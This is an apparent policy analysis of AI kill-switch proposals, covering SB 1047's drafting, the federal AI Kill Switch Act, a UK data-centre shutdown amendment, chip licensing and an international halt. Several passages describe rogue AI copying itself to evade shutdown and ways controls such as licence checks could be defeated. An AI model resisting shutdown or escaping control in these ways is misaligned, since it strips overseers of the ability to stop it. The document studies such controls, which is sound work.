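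How long a limited duty would be useful depends on how quickly open models catch up with closed ones. Suppose, for illustration, that the lag is nine months. If a dangerous ability first appeared in a hosted model in January, the developer could shut off access to it until about October, when a free open model would offer the same ability to anyone with the hardware. Software companies could use those nine months to fix the flaws that the model had learned to exploit. With a lag of three months, they would have until April. Distillation could shorten the lag. A duty on hosted services therefore gives companies time to prepare for each new ability, and developers will be able to shut off the newest abilities for as long as closed models keep their lead.

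After the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, the company's chief executive, Clem Delangue, said that AI safety would be solved in the open, "with broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere". His argument is relevant to shutdown bills, though he was not commenting on one. If attackers and defenders rely on the same hosted model, an order to shut it down during an attack would also take it away from the defenders. The model's provider could avoid this by suspending only the attackers' accounts, if it could identify them.

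The federal AI Kill Switch Act could also cover some public copies of open-weight models, because it can apply to a company that sells access to a model it did not train. A cloud business that hosted another company's open-weight model would need a working switch for its own service if it earned $500 million a year from the model. Few hosts are likely to earn that much from one open model, so lawmakers would have to lower the revenue threshold before the Act covered many public copies.

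### The campaign against SB 1047

SB 1047 covered models that cost more than $100 million to develop and used more than 10²⁶ calculations in training. It also covered versions of these models fine-tuned at a cost of more than $10 million, with a lower computing threshold. When Gibson Dunn wrote its guide, the models available to the public fell just short of the main threshold, and the firm expected the next generation to cross it. Developers would have had many duties besides the shutdown requirement, including writing and publishing a safety protocol, hiring an outside auditor every year from 2026 and reporting safety incidents within 72 hours.

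By mid-July 2024 the opponents of SB 1047 included the investment firms a16z and Y Combinator, much of Big Tech and a number of open-source organisations, according to Fortune (2024). Several well-known researchers also opposed it, including Li, Meta's chief scientist Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng, who founded the Google Brain research group. The opponents said the bill could concentrate AI in a few rich companies, stifle small developers and let China take the lead. Ng told Fortune that some proposals to regulate AI were sensible but that SB 1047 was "not one of them". He was condemning the whole bill rather than the shutdown clause in particular, and he spoke six weeks before the final text.

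Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most prominent AI scientists, supported California's SB 1047. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, called it a "light touch, basic safety bill". Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice, a youth organisation that co-sponsored it, said he hadn't expected such a massive counter-offensive. The dispute also became personal. Garry Tan, who runs Y Combinator, responded to a list of supporters with links to effective altruism (EA), a movement concerned with existential risk from AI, by writing "EA just doing EA things". Wiener said, "I did not appreciate how toxic the division is," according to Reason's *California Lawmakers Face Backlash Over Doomsday-Driven AI Bill*.

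Wiener made concessions, two of which the Carnegie Endowment (2024) describes as responses to the open-source community. One was a $10 million threshold for fine-tuning, which spared people who adapt a large model cheaply. The other limited key requirements to models "controlled by the developer".

Legislators made a third concession at Anthropic's request, Brookings reports, changing the bill so that California's attorney general could sue only when critical harm was imminent or had already happened. An earlier version would have allowed a suit over negligent safety practices before any harm. Brookings calls this the most significant amendment, and it probably weakened the shutdown duty too. A company that had never built a shutdown switch would have faced little risk of a suit from the attorney general until harm was imminent, when it would have been too late to start preparing.

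The concessions didn't win over the main opponents. Members of Congress sided with Li. Fortune (2024) reported that eight of them urged Newsom in August to veto the bill, and that Representative Nancy Pelosi called it "well-intentioned but ill informed". Bengio defended the bill in a commentary for Fortune (2024), calling it "a positive and reasonable step" that would encourage research on AI safety. An essay in The Nation (2024) dismissed as "malarkey" the charge that the bill was designed to end open-source AI.

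The Assembly passed SB 1047 on 28 August. On 17 September Newsom signed several other AI bills and said he was still undecided about this one. He vetoed it on 29 September.

### What Newsom objected to

In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objects to which models the bill covered and does not mention the shutdown clause or open-source models. He says that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models may turn out to be just as dangerous or more so. He also says the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting or made critical decisions, and imposed strict standards on "even the most basic functions" of a large system. He wanted rules based on evidence about how AI systems and their abilities were developing.

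The veto is therefore poor evidence that California rejected the idea of a kill switch. Newsom agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, rejected the claim that there was no problem to solve, and wrote that "safety protocols must be adopted". He did not give the companies' opposition as a reason for the veto, though one may suspect that the lobbying influenced him, since his letter mentions early on that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies.

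The bill's supporters criticized the veto. Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund called it an "unnecessary and dangerous gamble with the public's safety" in a statement published by the California State Senate. The newsletter thezvi replied to Newsom line by line and said the bill mostly required a company to have a safety policy, disclose it and follow it.

Newsom's argument about size applies at least as well to the AI Kill Switch Act, which also has a cost threshold and adds a revenue test. Distillation strengthens the argument, because a small student model with some of its teacher's dangerous abilities can cost far less than $100 million. But if Congress lowered the threshold to include such models, it would burden the start-ups and universities that Li wanted to protect.

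His preferred alternative, regulating a system by its use, works poorly for a shutdown duty. A general-purpose model has no single use, and its developer can't predict where an emergency will start. A rule limited to high-risk settings, such as hospitals and power stations, would not have covered the internal test that led to the Hugging Face breach.

### Firms that stop at the minimum

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, thinks a mandate could make companies less careful. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, he says regulation can produce a lowest common denominator that no one tries to exceed. He calls this "a sort of false baseline of safety", which companies would settle for meeting "as opposed to competing on safety".

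Suppose a federal rule required every company to be able to stop its model within an hour. A company that could already do it in five minutes would pass the audit, and so would one that took 55. The faster company might decide that its extra engineers were a waste of money. If enough companies reasoned this way, the average shutdown would get slower even though every company obeyed the law.

This could happen only if companies were already doing better than the minimum, for reasons that a law would weaken. Axios reported in September 2026 that AI companies were building emergency brakes without a federal mandate. But competition on safety works only if customers can tell which company is safer, and outsiders can rarely watch a shutdown test. Nat Purser, whose institute wants compulsory audits, told AP that oversight gets harder as models become more powerful. Published audits would let customers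 compare companies, so a mandate might create some of the competition that Thierer wants to protect.

The AI Kill Switch Act also gives companies some reasons to go beyond the minimum. The Department of Homeland Security would have to reissue the shutdown rule every year, which would let it raise the standard as practice improved. When setting a fine, it would have to consider the company's good-faith efforts and whether the company had voluntarily disclosed the violation. Brookings points out that developers already owe a duty of reasonable care under ordinary negligence law, and courts don't generally treat compliance with a regulation as proof that a company has met that duty. A company that met the federal minimum but ignored an obvious danger could still lose a lawsuit.

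False assurance is a more serious problem when the switch might not work. According to Axios, researchers do not yet know whether humans can stop a system designed to evade them. An auditor can confirm that a company can stop an obedient model, but that is little evidence that it could stop one that hides copies of itself. If executives or officials took the certificate to cover both cases, they might approve a model they would otherwise have held back. Thierer's argument concerns companies that do too little, but even a company that did everything the law required could make this mistake. The bill could reduce the danger by requiring auditors to state which kinds of failure they tested.

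Thierer also doubts that the government could use the power quickly enough against a cyberattack. He describes the Hugging Face breach as a system doing what someone directed it to do and finding security flaws in the process. He is probably right about speed, since the Secretary would have to consult other officials before issuing an order. But the duty to maintain a switch would help even without an order, because the company could use the switch itself.

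### Whether doctors would need a kill switch

Senator Rand Paul asked about prescription software when he objected to Senator Kennedy's bill. A News reported that Kennedy had told the Senate the bill was about selling "an advanced AI model". The bill's scope therefore depends on what counts as "advanced". A definition based on what the software does, such as making medical decisions, could include thousands of products, while one based on training costs would include very few.

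SB 1047 and the AI Kill Switch Act both use costs in their definitions, so they are examples of how such a definition would work. The cases below are hypothetical, and "frontier model" means a model above both bills' size thresholds.

| Case | Shutdown duty under SB 1047? | Shutdown duty under the AI Kill Switch Act? |
|---|---|---|
| A firm trains a prescription checker from scratch for $2 million | No | No |
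| A hospital uses a frontier model through the developer's interface | No, since it only uses the model | No, since it does not sell access |
| A start-up spends $3 million fine-tuning a frontier model for pharmacies and earns $40 million a year | Not for the start-up, but the original developer must be able to stop versions it controls | No, since the revenue is too low |
| A health software company earns $600 million a year from a hosted product built on a frontier model | No, if it only uses the model | Probably |
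| A laboratory publishes the weights of a $150 million model and sells no service | Yes, for the copies it controls | Probably not |

No doctor in these examples has to build a switch. The large health software company comes closest to what Paul fears, and it could presumably afford one. The hospital is in a more awkward position, because it has no duty of its own but would lose the tool if the developer had to shut the model down. Paul's objection is stronger as a warning about dependence on a few models than about paperwork.

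The table also bears on Li's argument about universities. She conceded that academic models fell below SB 1047's threshold, but argued that universities would cross it if governments gave them the computing power they need. The AI Kill Switch Act addresses this by exempting academic and non-commercial use. A university that started selling access would lose the exemption, though the revenue test would still protect it for a long time.

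### Abuse of the power, and foreign rivals

Thierer's last two objections would apply even if the switch worked perfectly. He considers a mandatory kill switch over any communications technology "an extraordinarily dangerous capability if it's abused", and he sees a conflict with the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Reason cites a 2010 proposal for an "internet kill switch" for severe cyber emergencies. Its backers abandoned it, partly because of critics' fears for free speech and partly because central control would have created a single point of failure.

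The text of the U.S. House's AI Kill Switch Act gives this fear some support. Companies would have to be able to suspend any account, user or pattern of use that they or the Secretary identified as posing certain risks. These include the risk of violating the model's terms of service, which can prohibit a great deal of lawful speech. The Secretary would first have to find that a covered incident had occurred, but the bill defines loss of control so broadly that a determined official might not find this hard. Congress could remove most of the problem by deleting the reference to terms of service. Kennedy's approach avoids it altogether by leaving the decision to the company.

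Thierer says that "American law does not govern Chinese systems or global systems" and that a mandate could put US developers at a disadvantage. In support, the Reason article cites commercial drones, a market that China came to dominate under looser rules while American companies faced years of approvals. Thierer adds that drones can deliver blood to remote villages in Africa, which he says is illegal in the United States. The comparison would fit a law that made companies seek permission before releasing a model, but under the AI Kill Switch Act a company could release a model whenever it liked, provided it could switch the model off afterwards. The delay should therefore be much shorter than the one drone makers faced.

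Thierer's point about jurisdiction is harder to answer. The bill's definition of a covered company is not limited to American firms, and the department could investigate abroad where the law allowed. A Chinese company with $500 million in revenue from a hosted model could therefore fall under the Act, but the department would struggle to inspect its servers or collect a fine. If the company published the model's weights instead, Americans could run the model on rented machines in the United States, and an order to an American developer would not stop them.

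## The case that a developer's switch is too little and computing itself must be stoppable

Supporters of compute-level shutdown want governments to be able to stop AI by disabling chips, data centres or networks, because the company that owns a computer can stop any model running on it, no matter who developed the model. They consider a developer's switch useless once a thief has the weights, when the dangerous model is foreign or of unknown origin, or when the developer refuses to act.

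Suppose a thief copies a one-terabyte model and loads it onto a rented server with eight chips. The developer notices nothing, because the thief's requests never pass through its machines. The server's owner could stop the stolen copy in seconds, but only if someone could identify which server it was on.

Chips, unlike weights, are physical objects that sit in one place, use a lot of electricity and have an owner. Only a few companies can make the most advanced ones. But chips also run other people's work, so a switch on a whole data center stops far more unrelated work than a switch on one model.

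### Cutting off a cloud customer

SB 1047 would have imposed a shutdown duty on cloud companies as well as developers. The duty would have applied to anyone operating a computing cluster that could perform at least 10²⁰ calculations per second. When a customer used enough of the cluster to train a covered model, the operator would have had to record who the customer was, how it paid, what it wanted the computing for and which internet addresses it connected from. The operator would also have had to be able to promptly shut down everything the customer was using to train or run models.

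In an emergency, a cutoff of this kind would go roughly as follows:

1. The victim of an attack traces it to an internet address.
2. Public registers show which cloud company holds the address, and the company's logs show which customer was using it.
3. The company ends the customer's running instances and revokes its credentials, so that the customer's software can't start new ones.
4. The company freezes the customer's stored files, including any model weights, and keeps them as evidence.

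A cloud company can do the last two steps in minutes. Tracing the attack could take days if the attacker has routed it through other people's computers. The thief may also be using an account stolen from an ordinary business, which would lose its service.

The duty would have covered large training runs and little else. A cluster at the threshold would contain about 50,000 Nvidia H200 chips, based on their speed at 8-bit precision. Running at full speed, it could perform 10²⁶ calculations, SB 1047's main threshold for a covered model, in under 12 days. The thief's eight chips would need about 200 years, so the operator would probably not have had to check who was renting them. Legislators could extend the duty to smaller customers, but many are universities and start-ups, and checking each one would take time and money.

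A cutoff also depends on the cloud company being independent of the developer. If a developer rents its computing, the cloud company can stop it. But Google trains models in its own data centres, so an order to the operator and an order to the developer would go to the same company.

### Britain's proposed power over data centres

In May 2026 Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, proposed an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would give the British government the power to shut down data centres in an AI emergency. ControlAI backed the amendment but the government did not, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*. Sobel told MPs on 2 June that there was "no big red button to shut down a data centre", as Parallel Parliament's *Preparedness for National Emergencies Debate* (2026) records.

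UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) would allow regulations that let the Secretary of State order the shutdown of a whole data centre or only of AI systems in it. The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that an important computer network was compromised, that an AI system running in a data centre had caused or contributed to this, and that the result was a catastrophic risk. The clause defines such a risk as a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to essential services, significant damage to national security, or severe, large-scale harm to human life.

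Before any shutdown order, data centre operators would have to install the equipment needed to carry one out, set up a secure channel to the minister and hold regular emergency drills. Failing to do so would be a criminal offence. After a shutdown, a data centre could reopen only once its operator had reported the incident and taken steps to prevent another. The minister would have to explain the order to Parliament within seven days. The drills are the most useful part of the proposal, because an operator that had practised would know which machines it could stop without cutting off a hospital.

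Sobel said the power would cover two threats, AI-driven cyberattacks and the development of superintelligent AI in British data centres. He also said ministers could act on sufficient evidence that something was going to go wrong. The clause is narrower, because it requires an existing compromise and an AI system that is available to a substantial number of people in the UK or to essential services. A dangerous model that a company was secretly training in a British data centre would meet neither condition. Superintelligent AI appears only in a list of dangers the minister would have to report on every six months.

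Computer Weekly also says that data centres would get as much notice as possible and could challenge a shutdown in the High Court, but the clause's text offers less. If the minister closed premises or turned off systems because of a suspected breach of the preparation rules, the operator would get written notice afterwards. It could then ask the High Court to cancel or change the requirements or to award compensation. The clause gives no such right to an operator that obeyed a shutdown order, though it could presumably seek judicial review. The clause also doesn't expressly make it an offence to ignore the shutdown order itself. A minister writing the regulations could have dealt with both gaps.

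Seven Labour MPs, two Conservatives, one member of the Welsh party Plaid Cymru and one independent sponsored the clause with Sobel. The Commons debated it on 16 June, together with many other amendments, but it fell without a vote. Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) lists votes on only three amendments, all about other subjects, before the bill passed its third reading.

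Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, took up the idea in the House of Lords, and the government rejected his version. TechRadar's *Why kill switches won’t contain AI incidents* reports that ministers argued Britain cannot simply turn AI off, and that blocking models at home would not stop people building or misusing them elsewhere. This is a good reason to expect little from blocking access to foreign models, but a weaker argument against stopping machines in Britain. A government would presumably want to end an attack from a data centre near London even if the attacker could start again from another country.

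Britain's dependence on foreign companies is a bigger limitation. *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security* (Kelly, 2026) takes its title from the complaint of a cloud provider that also wants British firms to rely less on foreign technology. Dame Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, cited the competition regulator in the June debate when she said that Amazon and Microsoft have 70% to 80% of the public cloud market (Westminster Brief, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, 2026). A British minister could order the two companies to close a data centre in London, but not one in Virginia that serves British customers.

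The government refused a kill switch but has asked for other powers. On 19 October it tabled an amendment to help it learn how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, appears to describe the same clause and says it would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems.

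UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments to be moved in Grand Committee* (2026) includes a government power that comes closer to a switch. A minister could order the provider of an essential service to remove or disable a supplier's product if it posed a risk to national security, wherever the supplier was based. An electricity company might have to disconnect a foreign AI system, for example, but the system would keep running for everyone else. The minister would also have to allow a reasonable period for compliance, so the power is better suited to removing an untrustworthy supplier's product than to stopping an attack in progress.

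### What else stops when a data centre stops

A data centre often holds the computers of many unrelated organisations. In TechRadar, an executive at the software company ThoughtSpot argues that a large business runs thousands of connected models and services, and that shutting them all down to stop one agent could do more damage than the agent. He would rather companies knew exactly which systems an agent could reach and cut off only its access to them.

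Shutting down computing could be expensive. In the British debate, Liberal Democrat MP Victoria Collins said the 2025 cyberattack on Jaguar Land Rover had cost the carmaker and its suppliers between £1.6 billion and £2.1 billion. A government that shut down a large shared data centre could interrupt hundreds of businesses at once rather than one manufacturer, though probably for less time. A minister would have to weigh the cost of a shutdown against the harm the AI might do, with little time to estimate either.

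An operator can reduce the damage by starting with the smallest step, disconnecting the suspect machines from the network. This stops an attack on anyone outside and preserves the contents of the machines' memory for investigators. If that fails, the operator can cut power to particular racks, the cabinets that hold the servers, and only then to the whole building. Banks and hospitals with servers in other racks would keep their service until that last step.

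This works only if the operator knows which customer's machines to isolate. It also works much better from inside the building, because data centres have batteries and diesel generators that keep them running when the grid fails, often for a day or more. If the operator refused to cooperate and the electricity company cut the supply, other buildings on the same line would lose power before the data centre did.

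A shutdown power is meant to limit the damage when prevention has failed and the customer or developer can't or won't act. ThoughtSpot's executive is right that most incidents need only a narrow response. He also says that no emergency power would have prevented the year's AI security incidents, which he blames on poor configuration and monitoring, but a shutdown power isn't meant to prevent incidents.

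### Chips that stop without a new licence

Powers over cloud companies and data centres reach only the machines that a government knows about. Some researchers would therefore put the switch in the chip. Analysts at RAND and at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, have studied such hardware-enabled mechanisms since 2024. One design would work like this:

1. The manufacturer gives each chip its own identity and a secure counter, and builds in a key for checking the licensing office's signature.
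2. The office issues a signed licence that allows that chip to run for a fixed time.
3. The chip checks the signature and counts down as it works.
4. If no new licence arrives before the count reaches zero, the chip stops or slows to a fraction of its normal speed.

The licensing office would stop a chip by not renewing its licence. A thief could block a remote "off" command by disconnecting a stolen chip from the internet, but a disconnected chip could not renew its licence and would stop working when the licence ran out. A licence could therefore stop a chip even if nobody knew where it was, or if it had been smuggled to a country that refused to cooperate.

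The licence's length determines how quickly the office could stop a chip and how badly a technical fault would affect everyone else. The illustrative figures below assume that expiry dates are spread evenly and that chips renew their licences only when they run out.

| Length of licence | Longest a chip could run after the office refuses renewal | Share of chips idle after a one-day failure at the office |
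|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1 hour | All of them |
| 7 days | 7 days | About 14% |
| 30 days | 30 days | About 3% |

An hourly licence would expire soon enough to help in some emergencies, but a single fault could halt much of the world's AI. A monthly licence would be much safer for hospitals but nearly useless against a cyberattack, which might be over before the licence expired. Chips could renew early to guard against faults, but then they would have more time left when an emergency began. Monthly licences are better suited to slower problems, such as stolen chips or a company that defies an order for weeks.

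Any such system would attract attackers. A hostile state that knocked out the licensing office could stop its enemies' chips without touching them. A state that stole the office's signing key could escape the control by issuing its own licences. The office could divide the key among several institutions, so that an attacker would have to steal from more than one, and keep backup offices in different places. These precautions would make the system harder to attack, but also slower and more expensive to run.

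Fear of remote switches came up in the June debate in the Commons, when the chair of Parliament's national security committee warned that Norway and Denmark had found kill switches in hundreds of buses imported from China, and that these could have disabled whole public transport networks. Nvidia also opposed such switches in August 2025, saying that its chips had no kill switches and should not have them. The Chinese authorities had just summoned the company to explain suspected backdoors in chips it sold in China. American law could require kill switches in chips, but customers in other countries might then buy from someone else.

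Licences also wouldn't cover chips sold before licensing became compulsory, unless the manufacturer could add the check through an update that owners couldn't remove. If the world's AI computing power doubled each year and all new chips needed licences, the older chips would provide only an eighth of the total after three years. Training a frontier model without a licence would then be much harder, but a thief with a stolen model would be almost unaffected, because running it takes only eight old chips.

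A licence also cannot be used to stop one model while leaving others running on the same chips. If the office refused to renew the licence of a company that used the same chips for an attack and for medical scans, both would stop. The office could reduce the problem by licensing small groups of chips separately, but it would still have to find out what each group was being used for.

### Checking where a chip is

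A location check gives a government some of the information it needs to use the other powers. The usual method relies on the speed of light. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with its secret key and returns it, and the server times the exchange. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 5 milliseconds, the chip must be within about 500 kilometres of the server.

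A chip's reply can't travel faster than light, so a fast enough reply proves that the chip is near the server. If a smuggler moved a chip from Singapore to Beijing, about 4,500 kilometres away, a Singapore server would wait at least 45 milliseconds for its reply over fibre. A slow reply doesn't prove that the chip is far away, because the network might just be busy. One trusted server would therefore cover only a limited area.

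Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. The bill would require location checks on advanced chips sold abroad, mainly to catch smuggling. A check alone would stop nothing, because it doesn't show what a chip is calculating and a smuggler could refuse to answer it. Checks would be much stronger if combined with licences, because the licensing office could refuse to renew the licence for any chip whose location wasn't proven. Even then, they would not find a stolen model running in a data centre where the chips were supposed to be.

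### A halt agreed between states

A government that stopped every dangerous model on its own territory would still be exposed to models elsewhere. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, therefore wants states to build an international "off switch", meaning the technical and legal capacity to restrict dangerous AI together. They would build it before deciding whether to call a halt.

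In November 2025, MIRI researchers published a draft agreement under which the United States and China would lead a group of countries in counting their AI chips and placing every cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips under monitoring. Members would ban training runs above 10²⁴ calculations, a hundredth of SB 1047's main threshold. Inspectors and technical checks would verify what the chips were doing. This raises questions of counting and proof that also apply to copies of models. Members would also restrict some research, because a better training method can produce a more capable model without more calculations.

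The plan would stop the development of more powerful models and allow people to keep using existing ones that were safe. It would therefore be poorly suited to an emergency in which an existing model is attacking someone. A server with eight H200 chips, which are about as fast as H100s, could run a stolen model with a trillion parameters, but it falls below the 16-chip limit. If the members lowered the limit to include such servers, inspectors would have to find many more small sites.

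MIRI thinks the agreement would be technically sufficient if states adopted it now, but that advances in AI could weaken it. It also concedes that the political will does not yet exist. The economic cost would be very large, since companies have invested hundreds of billions of dollars in the expectation of better models. People who think superintelligence could cause human extinction think this cost is justified, while those who think the risk is remote think it is far too high for so little benefit.

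States might also refuse to join, or join and cheat. Members would have some leverage over them, because the most advanced chips come from a few factories that rely on specialised machinery from a few countries. A state outside the agreement could find it hard to expand its computing capacity quickly, but it could still use the chips it already had, and China has been building its own chip industry. An agreement without either of the two leading countries would mostly restrain the countries least likely to build the most dangerous models.

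### If nobody has prepared

Vox points out that a rogue AI trying to avoid shutdown would quickly copy itself to other servers, so stopping it might mean shutting down large parts of the internet. The RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines that option and two others: a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse and specialised AI tools to fight the rogue system. Vermeer chose measures that one country could, in principle, take quickly and on its own.

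A nuclear explosion high above the ground produces an electromagnetic pulse, which causes strong electric currents in wires and circuits below. An American test over the Pacific in 1962 put out street lights in Hawaii, about 1,450 kilometres away. A pulse strong enough to disable data centres would probably also damage power grids, hospital equipment and water pumps, while a well-shielded data centre might survive.

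Shutting down the internet would do less physical damage, but it wouldn't stop the AI. Every copy would keep running on its own machine and could spread again once the connections returned. A shutdown would also require persuading or forcing the operators of tens of thousands of independently run networks to disconnect. If they did, the people responding to the emergency would lose one of their main ways of communicating.

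Specialised AI tools might be more precise, but they would have to break into other people's computers to find and disable the rogue system. They could damage those computers or spread out of control themselves.

Deep News' *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI?* (2025), a summary of the study, reports that none of the three is a reliable answer to a global AI crisis, and cites massive uncertainties and catastrophic collateral damage. Vermeer's study did not set out to judge licensed chips, powers over data centres or treaties, all of which would take years to prepare. Its results make these measures look more attractive, because a government that had prepared nothing would have only drastic options left.

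Even a prepared government would need to know where to act. RAND also ran an exercise, described in *Infinite Potential*, in which participants played senior US security officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Identifying the attacker emerged as key to shaping an international response. In the game, the players took about a week to learn that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible. A power to shut down data centres would have been of little use that week, because nobody would have known which ones to stop.

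## What the legal texts say must stop

A law that gives developers a shutdown duty needs to define what they must stop, whereas a power to close a whole data centre does not. California's legislators rewrote their definition repeatedly in 2024, while the sponsors of the federal AI Kill Switch Act did not write one. European law takes its terms from product safety, so a company "withdraws" or "recalls" a model.

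### How SB 1047's "full shutdown" narrowed

The California Legislature's version history of SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), lists ten amendments between March and August 2024. The 8 April draft defined a full shutdown most broadly. The model had to cease operating, "including all copies and derivative models", on every computer and storage device in the custody, control or possession of "a person", which could be any individual, company or other non-governmental organisation. Read literally, this required a developer to be able to stop a copy on a stranger's laptop. The drafters may have meant only the developer's own machines, since the duty fell on the developer, but they didn't include that limit in the definition.

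The mention of storage devices was also confusing. A lawyer could argue that a backup needed no action because a file on a disk isn't operating, or that the developer had to lock or delete it.

The April draft defined derived models loosely, including modified copies and combinations with other software. It excluded only an "entirely independently trained" model. A model distilled from another model's outputs is arguably not independent of it, so the draft may have covered distilled models.

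Developers were exempt from this broad shutdown duty once they could reasonably exclude the possibility that their model had a hazardous capability, such as helping someone make a weapon that could cause mass casualties. They could then publish the weights without keeping a way to shut the model down.

On 5 June the California Legislature replaced "a person" with the original model's developer or the operator of a large computing cluster. It also exempted copies obtained under a licence that the licensor did not grant at its own discretion or negotiate separately. Open-weight licences usually work this way, because anyone who accepts the standard terms can get the model. Supporters of open-source models had worried that only closed models could meet the requirement, according to MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal*.

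The new exemption did not cover stolen copies, because a thief has no licence. A stolen copy on a large cloud cluster therefore still fell under the definition, while a lawfully downloaded copy on a neighbouring server did not. The developer would have needed a way to shut down the stolen copy, even though it was the one the developer was least likely to know about.

The California Chamber of Commerce complained that the exclusions were hard to interpret and "altogether insufficient". The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis for a hearing on 18 June, quotes the complaint and proposes a different definition. Under it, a full shutdown means stopping any of three things: the training of a covered model, a covered model itself, or "all covered model derivatives controlled by a developer". The last phrase added developer control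 to the definition in the form that survived.

The committee wanted developers to be able to put the shutdown mechanism in the hardware that trained or ran a model, rather than in the model. It also wanted to exclude derived models outside the developer's control. It wrote that open-source programmers could "rest easy" because the models they downloaded would not contain a permanent kill switch.

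The committee's amendments also made developers responsible for unmodified copies of their models. The bill had exempted derived models from most of its duties and counted unmodified copies as derived models, so a developer could have copied its model to a second set of machines and claimed that the copy was exempt.

The June wording still had a flaw. Because it said "any", a company that could halt only its training runs might have claimed to have a full shutdown capability. The final bill, which the California Legislature passed in late August, required a developer to be able to stop all three: the training run, the model itself where a developer controlled it, and every derived model that a developer controlled.

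The final text also narrowed the duty by replacing the loose description of derived models with a closed list of copies: unmodified, modified by means other than fine-tuning, fine-tuned within certain limits, or combined with other software. A model distilled from another isn't a copy of it, so it fell outside the list. But the committee had removed the exemption for models without hazardous capabilities, so the final duty applied to every model above the size threshold.

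The definition also left a gap for checkpoints. Suppose a developer planned a training run of 2 × 10²⁶ calculations and saved a checkpoint after 0.9 × 10²⁶. The checkpoint would have been below the 10²⁶ threshold, so it would not have been a covered model, and it would not have been a copy of the finished model either. After a "full shutdown" of the finished model, the developer could plausibly have argued that it was still allowed to put the checkpoint into service, although a court might have rejected that reading.

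A clause that was not in the committee's June text required a developer carrying out a shutdown to "take into account, as appropriate" the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. Critical infrastructure meant systems whose failure would have a debilitating effect on security, the economy, public health or safety in California. A developer could therefore have left one hospital network's version running for a few hours while it stopped the others. But the clause did not require the developer to warn the hospital or arrange a replacement, and it gave no method for weighing the disruption against the reason for the shutdown.

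### What "control" could mean

The final bill did not define "control", which could mean the technical ability to end a model's processes or a contractual right to make someone else end them.

The two meanings lead to different results for a cloud company that resells a model. Suppose the developer delivers the weights, and the cloud company runs them on its own machines and bills its own customers. The developer has no password for those machines, so it lacks technical control. But it has contractual control if the contract lets it demand that the cloud company stop within an hour. The April and June drafts would have covered the cloud company's machines in either case, because they named other holders as well as the developer.

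The same problem is harder when a firm runs licensed weights on leased machines, as in the case Colgan and colleagues imagine. The developer could cancel the licence, but this would only make the firm's continued use unlawful. Few people would call that control over a running model, though a lawyer could argue that it is.

The technical meaning is easier to audit, because an inspector can ask the developer to stop a copy and watch the result. But it gives developers a reason to give up control, since a company could try to avoid the duty by licensing its weights to an independent operator and keeping no right to stop the operator's copy. SB 1047 had two rules against evasion. A court could hold affiliated companies jointly liable if they had structured themselves to avoid liability, and a contract could not shift a developer's liability to its customers. Neither rule would have helped much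 against an independent operator, because the developer would have argued that it never had a duty to stop that operator's copy.

Supporters of the bill favoured the narrow meaning for downloaded copies of open-weight models. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* treats all such copies as outside the developer's control, while the Future of Life Institute's *SB 1047 Media Advisory* (2024) says only that the limit exempts "most open-source models". A court would probably have given more weight to the committee's analysis than to either document, because the analysis was written for the legislators considering the bill.

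The separate duty on cloud operators partly filled the gap. In the committee's June version, it covered only resources used to train a covered model, but the final bill extended it to resources used to "train or operate models under the customer's control". The operator might thus have been able to shut down a large customer's copy of a model that the developer no longer controlled.

California's legislators later considered a much weaker rule. In 2025 the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed amendments to another AI bill, SB 53, that would require developers to disclose whether they could still shut down a model under their control after a critical incident. Developers would not have to maintain that ability, so one could comply by disclosing that it could not shut the model down.

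### "Shut down" in the AI Kill Switch Act

The AI Kill Switch Act lists "shut down" alongside "stop inference" and "terminate user access". The U.S. House text defines nine terms, including "affiliate" and "red-teaming", but not "shut down". Courts usually assume that legislators don't repeat themselves in a list, so a shutdown should involve more than stopping inference and cutting off users. The Act also lists suspension and shutdown separately among the graduated measures that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) must consider, which suggests that the sponsors meant something more lasting than a suspension.

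A company under an emergency shutdown order must preserve the model's weights, so shutdown cannot mean deletion. Investigators may need the weights to work out why the model misbehaved, and the company will need them to restore its service if the order was a mistake. But keeping the weights also lets the company restart the model whenever it likes, so an auditor would have to check both that the model has stopped and that it stays off.

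California's June draft also distinguished shutdown from deletion. Its remedies included a court order for a full shutdown and a separate order to delete the model and its weights. The final bill referred only in general terms to injunctions and other relief.

A federal shutdown might mean stopping the model's training, if it is more than stopping inference and less than deletion. But the bill does not mention training runs, and it defines the covered technology as a system already "developed". A company ordered to shut down one model could argue that it was free to keep training the next version.

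A shutdown could also extend to the harness that lets a model act as an agent, because the bill's definition of an AI system includes software, hardware or tools that operate autonomously by using AI. Under that reading, the company would have to end the agent's programs and revoke its credentials as well as stop the model. This would improve on a duty that covers only models, since a harness can keep running on another company's model.

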